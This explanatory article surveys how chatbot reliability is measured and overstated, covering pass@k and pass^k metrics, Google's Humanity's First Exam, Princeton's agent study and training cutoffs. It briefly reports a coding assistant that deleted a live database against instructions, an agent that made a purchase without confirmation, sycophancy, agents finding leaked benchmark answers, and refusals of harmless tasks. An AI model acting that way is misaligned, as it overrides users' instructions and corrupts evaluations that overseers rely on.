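# Real-World Reliability and Overstated Capability of General-Purpose Chatbots

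## What a general-purpose chatbot is and how its reliability is measured

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company sells for any task, unlike older chatbots, which handled a single job such as booking tickets. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A user makes a request in ordinary language and receives text, code, an image or a finished piece of work. People use these systems to look up facts, draft letters, write software and ask about symptoms or contracts. In late 2025, at least 700 million people a week used the leading ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts.

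These systems match or beat human experts on many written tests but fail at some tasks that most people find easy, a pattern that Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" capability. The same survey describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Part of that gap arises because the system tested differs from the one customers use.

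### The model and the product

Every chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. Developers adjust the model's billions of numerical weights until it predicts text from the internet and other sources well. They then refine it, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The weights then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Every model therefore has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Without an outside source, a model whose data end in March has no information about the result of a May election, but it may still name a winner if asked.

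Companies add other parts to a model before they sell it. System instructions are text, usually hidden from the user, that the product places before each conversation to set the tone and limits and often to give today's date. Retrieval fetches documents, usually from the web, for the model to use in its answer. Tools let the system run code or store notes from earlier conversations, and filters block some requests and replies. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A chatbot is an agent when it uses its tools to take actions over many steps, such as browsing, running code or changing records.

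The product can do better or worse than the model alone. Retrieval can supply this morning's news, but it can also supply a false page that the model then repeats. Many current models work through intermediate steps before answering, and they do better on hard problems when the company allows more computing power for this. Companies also keep changing the product's parts after release. Even the same question can get two different answers a minute apart, because a model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random.

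### Why capability and reliability come apart

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does what people want across repeated tries, rewordings, users and changing facts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency (the same result under the same conditions), robustness (little loss of performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches how often the system succeeds) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). The paper treats all four as independent of capability, since a very capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be dependable within its range.

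Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step must be right, and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing without an error is only about 36%. In general, a step accuracy of *p* gives a success rate of *p* to the power *t* over *t* steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same formula, a small gain on a test of single questions can be a very large gain in use. Raising step accuracy from 95% to 99% extends the longest task with better than even odds of success from 13 steps to 68.

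Real systems don't meet the formula's assumptions that errors are independent, accuracy is constant and the system never corrects itself. In the experiments of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models and 23,392 runs, found results both below and above the formula's predictions. Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks, where the formula predicted 33.0%. Across all ten models, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the formula applied to the short-task average would predict only about 34%. The 36% in the example illustrates why the two properties diverge and is not a forecast for any particular product.

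Bengio and colleagues give the broadest assessment of overall reliability, with evidence up to December 2025. They list hallucination (a false statement presented as fact), basic reasoning errors, failure on unfamiliar inputs and, for agents, misuse of tools. Their examples of hallucination include court precedents that do not exist, an invented discount for bereaved travellers and outdated information about events. They judge that systems generally became more reliable during 2025 and hallucinations less likely, but that mistakes on complex tasks remained common. Retrieval and better training reduce the failure rate, but no combination of methods is yet reliable enough for critical uses. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer, so they cannot offer the kind of numerical guarantee that is often required in other safety-critical industries.

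### Putting numbers on it

The simplest measure is pass@1, the chance that one try succeeds. If a chatbot answers a question correctly in eight of ten tries, its pass@1 on that question is about 80%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If tries are independent, a chatbot with a pass@1 of 80% has a pass@3 of 99% and a pass^3 of 51% on the same question.

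Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on the use. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test each attempt automatically and keep one that works. A company that answers thousands of customers needs every try to succeed, which is why *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On 25 banking tasks with eight tries each in *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none every time, while Claude Opus solved 17 at least once and six every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that many research papers report only pass@1, often from a single run.

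An average score also doesn't show which questions a chatbot gets wrong. A score of 80% may mean that every question has a one in five chance of a wrong answer, or that the chatbot always gets eight questions in ten right and always fails on the other two. In the second case, a user can learn which questions to avoid. Results from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggest that actual performance is somewhere between these two cases. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

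Calibration is the match between how confident a system's answers are and how often they are right. If a chatbot says it is "80% sure" of ten answers, it is well calibrated if eight are correct and overconfident if only five are. But a chatbot that attached 80% to every answer, and was right 80% of the time, would be well calibrated without helping its user decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures.

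Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Suppose two chatbots are asked the same ten questions. Chatbot A answers all ten and gets six right, while chatbot B answers six, gets five right and abstains on four. A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing, because it scores A at 60% and B at 50% even though A gave four wrong answers and B gave one.

### Kinds of evidence

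A fixed benchmark gives every model the same set of tasks with known answers. It is cheap to run and allows comparison over time, but it covers only what its makers included. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. A high rank also doesn't show that a model's work is good enough to use. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index.

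Repeated-run tests give a system the same task many times, sometimes in different words, to show how much a single success depended on luck. METR runs each task six times. High reliability is hard to verify. METR publishes the task lengths at which it expects models to succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but gives no figure for 99%. That would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

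Neither method necessarily tests the product that people use. An audit of the live service does, because testers ask questions through the app or website, where retrieval, filters and system instructions all affect the answers. An audit is good evidence of what customers received on the days of the test, but the auditors choose the questions and cannot test earlier versions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, titled its first report on a chatbot benchmark *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which suggests how quickly results can change.

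Researchers use randomized trials to test whether a chatbot leaves people better off. They randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot, or with one of two chatbots, and compare the results. Random assignment guards against a difference that arises because abler people chose the better tool. The model's score alone is a poor substitute, since Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that it does not reliably predict how well a person and a model do together. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to make the program as fast as the others did in eight. Because everyone had a chatbot, the result measures the gain from a newer model, not the gain from having a chatbot at all. Trials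 are also slow, so developers may have replaced the models by the time the results appear.

Records of incidents come from courts, news reports and companies' own disclosures. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Internal assessments had rated all three as capable. Such cases show that a failure can happen and how much damage it does, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the uneventful uses and minor failures seldom reach the news.

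### How claims get overstated

A chatbot looks more capable than it is when its developer reports the best of several attempts and readers assume there was only one. Scores can also overstate capability when the training data includes test questions, because the model may have memorized the answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers do not track or disclose this contamination. Multiple-choice tests add to the problem because a model can pick the right option using shortcuts that do not work when no options are given.

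Test tasks are also tidier than real work. METR describes its own as much "cleaner" than most paid labour, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole. Results can be poor when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests that models designed for them useful. Most benchmarks also don't involve real users, who may leave out the decisive fact or misread a correct reply.

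Similar methods inflate claims of failure. Testers may select questions because earlier models got them wrong, or build in a false premise, as in "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" Such questions are an efficient way to find weak points, but the failure rate on them does not estimate the rate on ordinary ones. Strict scoring can also raise the failure rate substantially. If one wrong detail fails a whole answer, a chatbot that gets 97% of details right will fail about a quarter of answers with ten details each. Reporting only the worst of many tries is as misleading as reporting only the best. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one error in 20 independent answers.

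A headline can misstate a study's finding, as happened with a shopping study by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims. The study put 220 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times per service. *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (The News International, 2026) reported that 86% of the questions produced a "repeatable factual conflict". *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time* (Cawley, 2026) presented this as a rate of wrong answers. But the 86% counts questions rather than answers, and when services disagree about a price, one of them may be right. Product.ai also has a commercial interest in doubts about AI shopping advice.

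Relying on results from old models is another source of exaggeration, because claims about failures quickly go out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the same series of measurements, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours.

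### What wide use could change

A model's weights stay the same however many people talk to it. Change comes from developers, who collect feedback and update the product, and from the people and organisations that give it more to do. Whether wide use makes chatbots more capable, more assertive or more powerful is therefore too broad a question to test, but it can be divided into three that evidence can answer.

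- Does use improve the system, or the output of its users? Tests before and after an update that drew on user feedback bear on the system, and randomized trials bear on the users. The two can diverge. Feedback can also do harm, since people may reward agreement, and training on their approval can produce sycophancy: agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.
- Does use make answers more definite? Assertiveness is the tendency to give a definite answer without hedging, warning or abstaining, whether or not it is correct. Researchers can count hedges and abstentions on the same questions across versions. They need to measure accuracy alongside, because a firmer answer is an improvement if it is also right more often.
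- Does use add permissions or influence? Power in this sense covers what a system may do in the world and how far it shapes what people believe and decide. Bengio and colleagues separate access, meaning channels such as an internet connection, from permissions, meaning authority for specific actions such as running code or making payments. Anyone with the product's settings can list both. Influence takes experiments that compare people's beliefs or decisions with and without the chatbot.

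A model can be given more permissions without becoming more capable or reliable. For example, a model that drafts payment orders can also send them as soon as its user gives it permission.

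## Repeating easy tasks: Humanity's First Exam and the Princeton agent study

Humanity's First Exam is a set of 544 questions, most of which people can answer in about a minute. Google published it on 24 November 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier benchmark of expert questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling (the hardest things it can do at least once) but do not show its floor (what it gets right every time). Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University had already run repeated tests on agents.

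Newer models are far more reliable than their predecessors on Google's questions, but the Princeton team found that reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose rapidly. Much of this difference comes from how the two teams define reliability.

### How Google built the questions

The project started from elementary mistakes people had shared on X and Reddit after new models came out. From these and other lists of failures, the team assembled 500 trial questions and sorted them into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, following a formatting rule or tracking where something has moved. It then wrote new questions, called seeds, each testing one skill. One question in the published part of the test asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

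A seed prompt had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had to fail it at least once in four tries. For each seed, the team wrote four variants that changed the names, wording or layout but required the same skill. Each variant also had to produce at least one failure, this time on a panel expanded to seven models. This left 315 families of five prompts each.

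Four people then tried each seed with pen and paper or a blank notepad, but no calculator, search engine or AI. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its seed, which removed 64 families. An audit removed another 115, nearly half of those remaining, for problems such as ambiguous pictures, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. Without the audit, the test would have exaggerated how unreliable models are, since some correct answers would have been marked wrong. The team then dropped one variant from each family, either one the audit had flagged or, if there was none, the one models passed most often.

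The finished test has 136 families of four prompts, covering 20 skills. Of these prompts, 316 include images and 228 are text only. Google released 112 prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers cannot train models on them.

### Turning six runs into a score

Each model answered every prompt six times, with no tools, system instructions or earlier conversation, so the results describe the models and not the products built on them. An older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong.

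If *c* of the six answers are correct, pass@1 is *c*/6. For the other two measures, imagine drawing four of the six answers at random without putting any back:

- pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4) / C(6, 4), the chance that at least one of the four is correct
- pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), the chance that all four are correct

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six.

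Suppose a model gets five of the six right. Its pass@1 is 83%. Only one answer is wrong, so any four include a correct one and pass@4 is 100%. But only five of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%. With four correct answers, pass^4 drops to 7%, and with three it is zero, although pass@4 is still 100%.

Raising 83% to the fourth power would give 48% instead of 33%. That rule works for independent tries with a known success rate, but six runs give only a rough estimate of the rate. Over many prompts, the drawing method gives the right value on average, whereas the fourth power of an observed rate is too high.

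Family pass^4 is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 scores, which gives the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all correct. If a model answers three prompts perfectly and slips once on the fourth, it has 23 correct answers out of 24 but a family pass^4 of only 33%. Family pass@4 is far more lenient, because it requires only one correct answer among the 16, even if the model never solves three of the four prompts. Kelly and colleagues' main measure is the difference between these two scores, which they call the Family Reliability Gap. Because the gap compares a very easy standard with a very hard one, its size should be interpreted carefully.

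### What the 18 models scored

The table gives results for eight of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning setting that Google tested.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
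| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five leading models answer 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five score 100% on family pass@4. They average 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires 16 answers to all be right. This requirement magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. The margin of error is about four points either way for the leader and seven or eight for many others, so the order of several neighbouring models in the ranking is uncertain.

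The strict score widens the gaps between the models but hardly changes their order, unlike in *Bank-World*. Ranking all 18 by pass@1 instead would swap only two pairs of adjacent models.

A low family pass^4 doesn't always mean that a model is erratic, either. GPT-6.2 Astra scores between 97.5% and 97.9% on pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4, so it hardly ever gets a prompt right on one run and wrong on another. It fails about 2% of the prompts nearly every time, and because these belong to different families, it fails almost 8% of the families. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to prompts that a model failed on all six runs and half to prompts that it passed on some runs and failed on others.

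Even consistent failures would be hard for a user to anticipate. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure have just one prompt that the model ever fails, and it solves the other three on every run. A user who had seen a chatbot answer three versions of a question correctly would have little reason to distrust it on the fourth.

Different models also tend to fail the same variant. In one family of prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together produced only 11. The variant had passed Google's audit, but the human raters answered only seeds, so there is no direct evidence that people find it as easy as its seed.

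### Seeing, counting and thinking for longer

To classify the mistakes, the team had Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer from each model for each prompt that model had failed. It attributed 73% of these answers to errors in visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon labelled the same answers and attributed 72% to visual errors.

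That share partly reflects the make-up of the test, since 58% of the prompts include an image. But the top nine models also do worse on families with images, where their family pass^4 is 64% to 89%, compared with 83% to 97% on text-only families.

In 40% of the failed combinations (32% by Gemini's labels), the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A miscount of one matters a good deal in a stock check, though rarely in a description of a holiday photo. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered a more familiar question than the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition Google had changed, or had accepted a false premise. Small models made most of the slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of those 132 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then wrote down a different one.

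Customers can choose how much a model reasons before it answers. On this test, more reasoning mainly makes models succeed more consistently. Gemini 4 Carbon solves every family at least once at both high and low effort, but its family pass^4 drops from 80.5% at high effort to 63.1% at low effort. Nearly all of the drop comes from text-based mathematical and rule-following tasks, where the score falls from 97.5% to 55.1%. On vision tasks, the score falls from 69.9% to 66.8%. Averaged over the 18 models, more effort adds 28.5 points on prompts that impose a constraint, such as a required format, and 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures.

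The effect also differs a lot between models. Kelly and colleagues found no measurable benefit for Gemini 4 Neon, although it generated about 12 times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5's family pass^4 nearly doubled, from 35.3% to 67.6%. Anyone who uses a model at a fast, cheap setting may therefore get a much less reliable system than its top published score suggests.

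The labels also covered hedging (expressing doubt or offering an alternative). Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The rates were lower when Gemini 4 Carbon did the labeling (26%, 10% and 6%), but the order was the same. Only 4% of wrong answers avoided giving any definite answer. A user of an OpenAI model would rarely have seen a warning on a wrong answer. But a warning is useful only if it is less common on right answers, and the team did not label those. The figures also come from a single round of testing, so they cannot show whether abstention has fallen between model generations.

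### Why the score is not an everyday error rate

Every prompt in the test was included because some model had already failed it, so a family pass^4 of 80.5% does not mean a chatbot fails one in five easy requests. Kelly and colleagues state that they selected tasks to expose blind spots and did not sample everyday queries. Converting the score into an ordinary error rate would require, among other things, the number of candidate questions that the whole panel had solved, which they do not give. For someone who asks a question once, pass@1 is also a closer guide than family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

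One wrong answer in 20, from a panel of five models with four tries each, was enough to admit a seed, so the test can include questions that most models nearly always get right. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after Google had finished collecting prompts, so they could not have been on the panel. However, answers from tested models did influence the audit and the choice of which variant to drop.

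The human baseline on the seeds in the final test was 90.8%, lower than the single-try score of 12 of the 18 models. This figure overstates human accuracy, because Google had already removed every seed that fewer than three of the four raters solved. On all 315 candidate seeds, human accuracy was 80.3%. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to the raters and four to the questions or their answer keys. Three of the four raters named a real treaty when one question asked about an event that never happened.

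Google also never measured people's reliability by the standard it applied to models. Each rater answered a seed once and saw none of its variants. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each of 16 answers, they would have only a 21% chance of getting all 16 right. Real people would probably do better, because someone who has found the right method can use it again. Still, the test provides no evidence that people would score close to 100%.

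People and models differ most clearly in the kinds of mistakes they make. On the candidate seeds, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%), perhaps partly because they had no calculator. On the final seeds, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical tasks. People who judge a question's difficulty by their own experience will therefore often misjudge where a model is likely to fail.

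Google counts refusals as failures, on the grounds that no model should refuse a harmless, basic task. This raises a question of fairness between companies, because only Anthropic's models refused any. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. The score also treats refusals and wrong answers alike, although a refusal is an obvious nuisance to users and they may not notice a wrong answer. Counting refusals as failures makes little difference to the ranking. When Kelly and colleagues counted every refusal, cut-off answer and technical error as correct, only three pairs of neighbouring models changed places.

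Google also has a commercial interest in the results, since it ranks its own models against competitors' models. Its staff wrote the questions and used Gemini to generate many of the images, and a Gemini model marked the answers. The rankings show no obvious favouritism, with OpenAI's models in first, second, fourth and sixth place. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and found that only about 3% might be defensible. Because the review covered only those answers, it could detect overly harsh marking but not wrong answers from Gemini that had been marked correct.

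The panel may have biased the test in the other direction. Of the seven models whose failures helped to select the prompts, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the prompts are more likely to expose weaknesses in Gemini and Claude than in GPT. Outsiders can check the 112 public prompts themselves, but they have to rely on Google for the other 432.

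### How the Princeton team tested agents

An agent that changes a flight booking has to get many steps right, and it can do damage if it gets one wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured more than whether the agent succeeded every time. They turned their four parts of reliability into 12 separate measures:

- For consistency, they ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the actions the agent took and the resources it used.
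- For robustness, they reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations, injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data. The score is accuracy under these conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1.
- For predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and compared the reply with the result.
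- For safety, an AI judge read the record of each task and looked for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and rated how serious they were.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score, because a rare disaster would disappear in an average.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). None is among the 18 models in Google's main results. Each model worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 from *τ-bench*. GAIA's questions require browsing the web, running code or reading files, and people typically answer more than 90% correctly. In the *τ-bench* tasks, the agent serves simulated airline customers and must follow the airline's policy while it books, changes or cancels flights. It succeeds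 only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. The database is also simulated, so mistakes harm nobody.

A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues, which the Princeton team relied on, had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was markedly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and that predictability and safety were better for almost every agent. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence wrongly looks overconfident if it is marked wrong because of a faulty key. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys explain only part of the unreliability that earlier tests had found.

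The team also had to fix its own methods, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public results page, describes. Agents could find GAIA's answers in a file and in copies on the web, and they could tell from a file path which benchmark they were taking. These leaks could have inflated accuracy, and the team closed them before producing the final results. It also fixed a missing-software problem that had made agents fail every task with a certain kind of spreadsheet.

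### Why an agent that always fails is consistent

A task's outcome consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With four successes in five runs, *p* is 0.8 and the score is 0.36. With three successes, the score is 0.04. Five successes give a score of 1, but so do five failures, so an agent that never completes a task scores as perfectly consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that does not simply repeat accuracy, and an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random. But a high score does not show that an agent is good at its tasks. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate of the 15 agents completes 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. An agent with 50.3% accuracy scores only 0.55, and the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.85.

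An early version of the paper used a different formula, described on Princeton's *Methodology* page. It compared the spread of results with the wrong maximum, so every mixed result came out below zero and the software rounded it up to zero. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore scored zero, the same as one that succeeded three times. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the team corrected it in the final version. Consistency figures from the early version make agents look less consistent than they were.

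### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced, but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks allow less variation because the agent has a short list of permitted actions, while on GAIA it can go anywhere on the web.

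Calibration improved clearly, and Claude models did best on it. Some of that gain may come from higher accuracy alone, since an agent that always reports 90% confidence is badly calibrated when it succeeds half the time and well calibrated when it succeeds 90% of the time. Agents also broke fewer rules. On the tracker, the least accurate agent avoids violations on 67% of tasks and the most accurate on 99%. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on the airline tasks.

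Consistency changed little. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action across runs but performed them in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the team attributes to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled failing tools and renamed data well, but some became much less accurate when the same instruction was reworded.

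Agents also made little progress at telling their good answers from their bad ones. The test measures how often an agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On the tracker, the 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent is one of the two at 0.54. Newer models improved somewhat on the airline tasks, but for most agents there, picking the most confident answers was no better than picking at random. This matters most where no person checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be useful to someone who reviews its output, but if its confidence doesn't help identify the other 10%, a company cannot send just those tasks to a human.

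Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of what agents do and that they used only one set of supporting software for each. An AI judge assessed safety, and other researchers could reasonably choose other measures. Where possible, the team also switched off the randomness in how a model picks its words, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. The airline set has only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for nearly four percentage points.

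Reliability also appears to improve more slowly than accuracy partly because of the scale. The least reliable agent on the tracker already has an overall reliability score of 0.69, partly because it earns credit for failing consistently, so reliability had less room to rise than accuracy. The most reliable agent scores 0.87, which covers 58% of the distance from 0.69 to a perfect 1. Between the same two agents, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, or 70% of the distance to 100%. By this measure, reliability still lags, but by much less than in the raw scores.

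### Are newer models more reliable?

Newer models were more reliable on Google's questions. Family pass^4 rose from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. None of these four models was on the panel that selected the prompts. Comparisons with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would be less fair, since the test includes prompts chosen because those models had failed them.

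The newer models are also more consistent from run to run. The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 on the same prompt, which measures how often a model's four runs gave mixed results, fell from 9.6 points for the older Sol model to 2.6 for the newer one, and from 9.2 to 3.8 for the two Fable models.

Princeton's outcome consistency can fall when Google's pass^4 rises. Suppose an old model fails a prompt on all six runs and its successor gets five of the six right. Pass^4 rises from 0% to 33%, while outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.44. If a later model then gets all six right, both scores reach their maximum. On hard tasks, agents may often be at the middle stage, where they have begun to succeed but not on every run. On Google's easy questions, the best models are close to succeeding every time.

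Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate test, anticipating the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but reply that agents are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. They add that agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. On their tracker, for example, two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9% score 0.55 and 0.67 for outcome consistency.

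Google's results strengthen the objection for simple, single questions. On these, accuracy on one try predicts almost the whole ranking, and GPT-6.2 Astra produces almost no mixed results. For longer work by agents, the Princeton reply still holds for the models in that study, the newest of which dates from May 2026. Google's test covers later models but gives them no tools and no task longer than a single answer.

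## Outdated and invented facts: Full Fact's daily questions and a made-up disease

Each question in Humanity's First Exam contains everything a person needs to answer it, but most questions people ask a chatbot, such as those about a tax rate, a pension or a rash, require outside facts. The chatbot can draw these facts from the model's weights or from documents that the product retrieves. Both sources can be out of date or contain things that somebody made up.

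### How a wrong fact reaches the user

A language model is likely to produce a statement that many of its training documents repeat, whether or not the statement is still true. It has no list of facts with dates attached.

The most obvious failures involve facts that change after the training cutoff, such as prices and office-holders. Even if the product gives the model today's date, the date alone doesn't show which facts have changed.

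A model can also give an outdated fact even when its training data include the current one. In October 2024 the British government raised the main rates of capital gains tax from 10% and 20%, which had applied since 2016, to 18% and 24%. A model with data up to early 2025 has learned from more than eight years of pages that quote the old rates and only a few months of pages that quote the new ones. If the question doesn't suggest a date, the model is more likely to give the old rates.

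Rare facts cause a different problem. Thousands of documents name the capital of France, but the opening hours of a village library may appear in only one, and a single mention may have almost no effect on the model's weights. The model can still produce believable hours because it has learned from the timetables of many other libraries. Whether it guesses or declines to answer depends partly on how its developer trained and tested it.

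A model can learn false claims in the same way as true ones, because training compares its predictions with documents and not with the world. Developers filter out spam and badly written pages, but no filter can check every claim on the web. To the user, all these errors look just like correct answers.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually state one training cutoff for a whole model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a single date can describe data from many sources. They introduced the effective cutoff, the date that matches a model's knowledge of a particular resource, such as an encyclopedia. It can differ from the stated cutoff and vary between resources.

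Their method tests how well a model predicts successive versions of the same text. An encyclopedia article about a city, for instance, changes when the city gets a new mayor or tram line. If a developer states a cutoff of 2023 but the model best predicts the wording of the 2021 versions, its effective cutoff for the encyclopedia is 2021. Outsiders can run this test without seeing the training data, which most developers keep secret. Cheng and colleagues found that effective cutoffs often differ drastically from the stated ones.

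Part of the reason is how developers collect web text. A crawl made this year also gathers pages written ten years ago, including old copies of articles that have since changed. Developers try to delete duplicates, but versions of an article that differ by a few sentences are not exact duplicates, so many old versions can remain. A model therefore may not be up to date to its stated cutoff, which is best read as the latest date from which the data contain much text.

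*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's cutoff from its answers to questions about dated events. It compares the point where accuracy falls with the model's release date and the cutoffs stated by its developer and by the model. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered accurately about events from the start of 2021 through late 2024. Its accuracy then dropped and its refusals rose sharply, so the benchmark puts its earliest probable cutoff at late 2024. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, when its built-in knowledge was already about half a year old.

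Grok 4 is a fairly clear case because it has one visible cutoff and tends to decline questions about later events. But a test on events can miss the problem that Cheng and colleagues identified, because an election result has no earlier version for a model to give instead. A model could answer questions about every major event up to its cutoff and still quote an outdated tax rate.

### Full Fact's 22 questions

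For ten weeks in 2026, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report from October 2026, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The first results cover 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One answer a day to each question comes to about 1,540 answers per chatbot.

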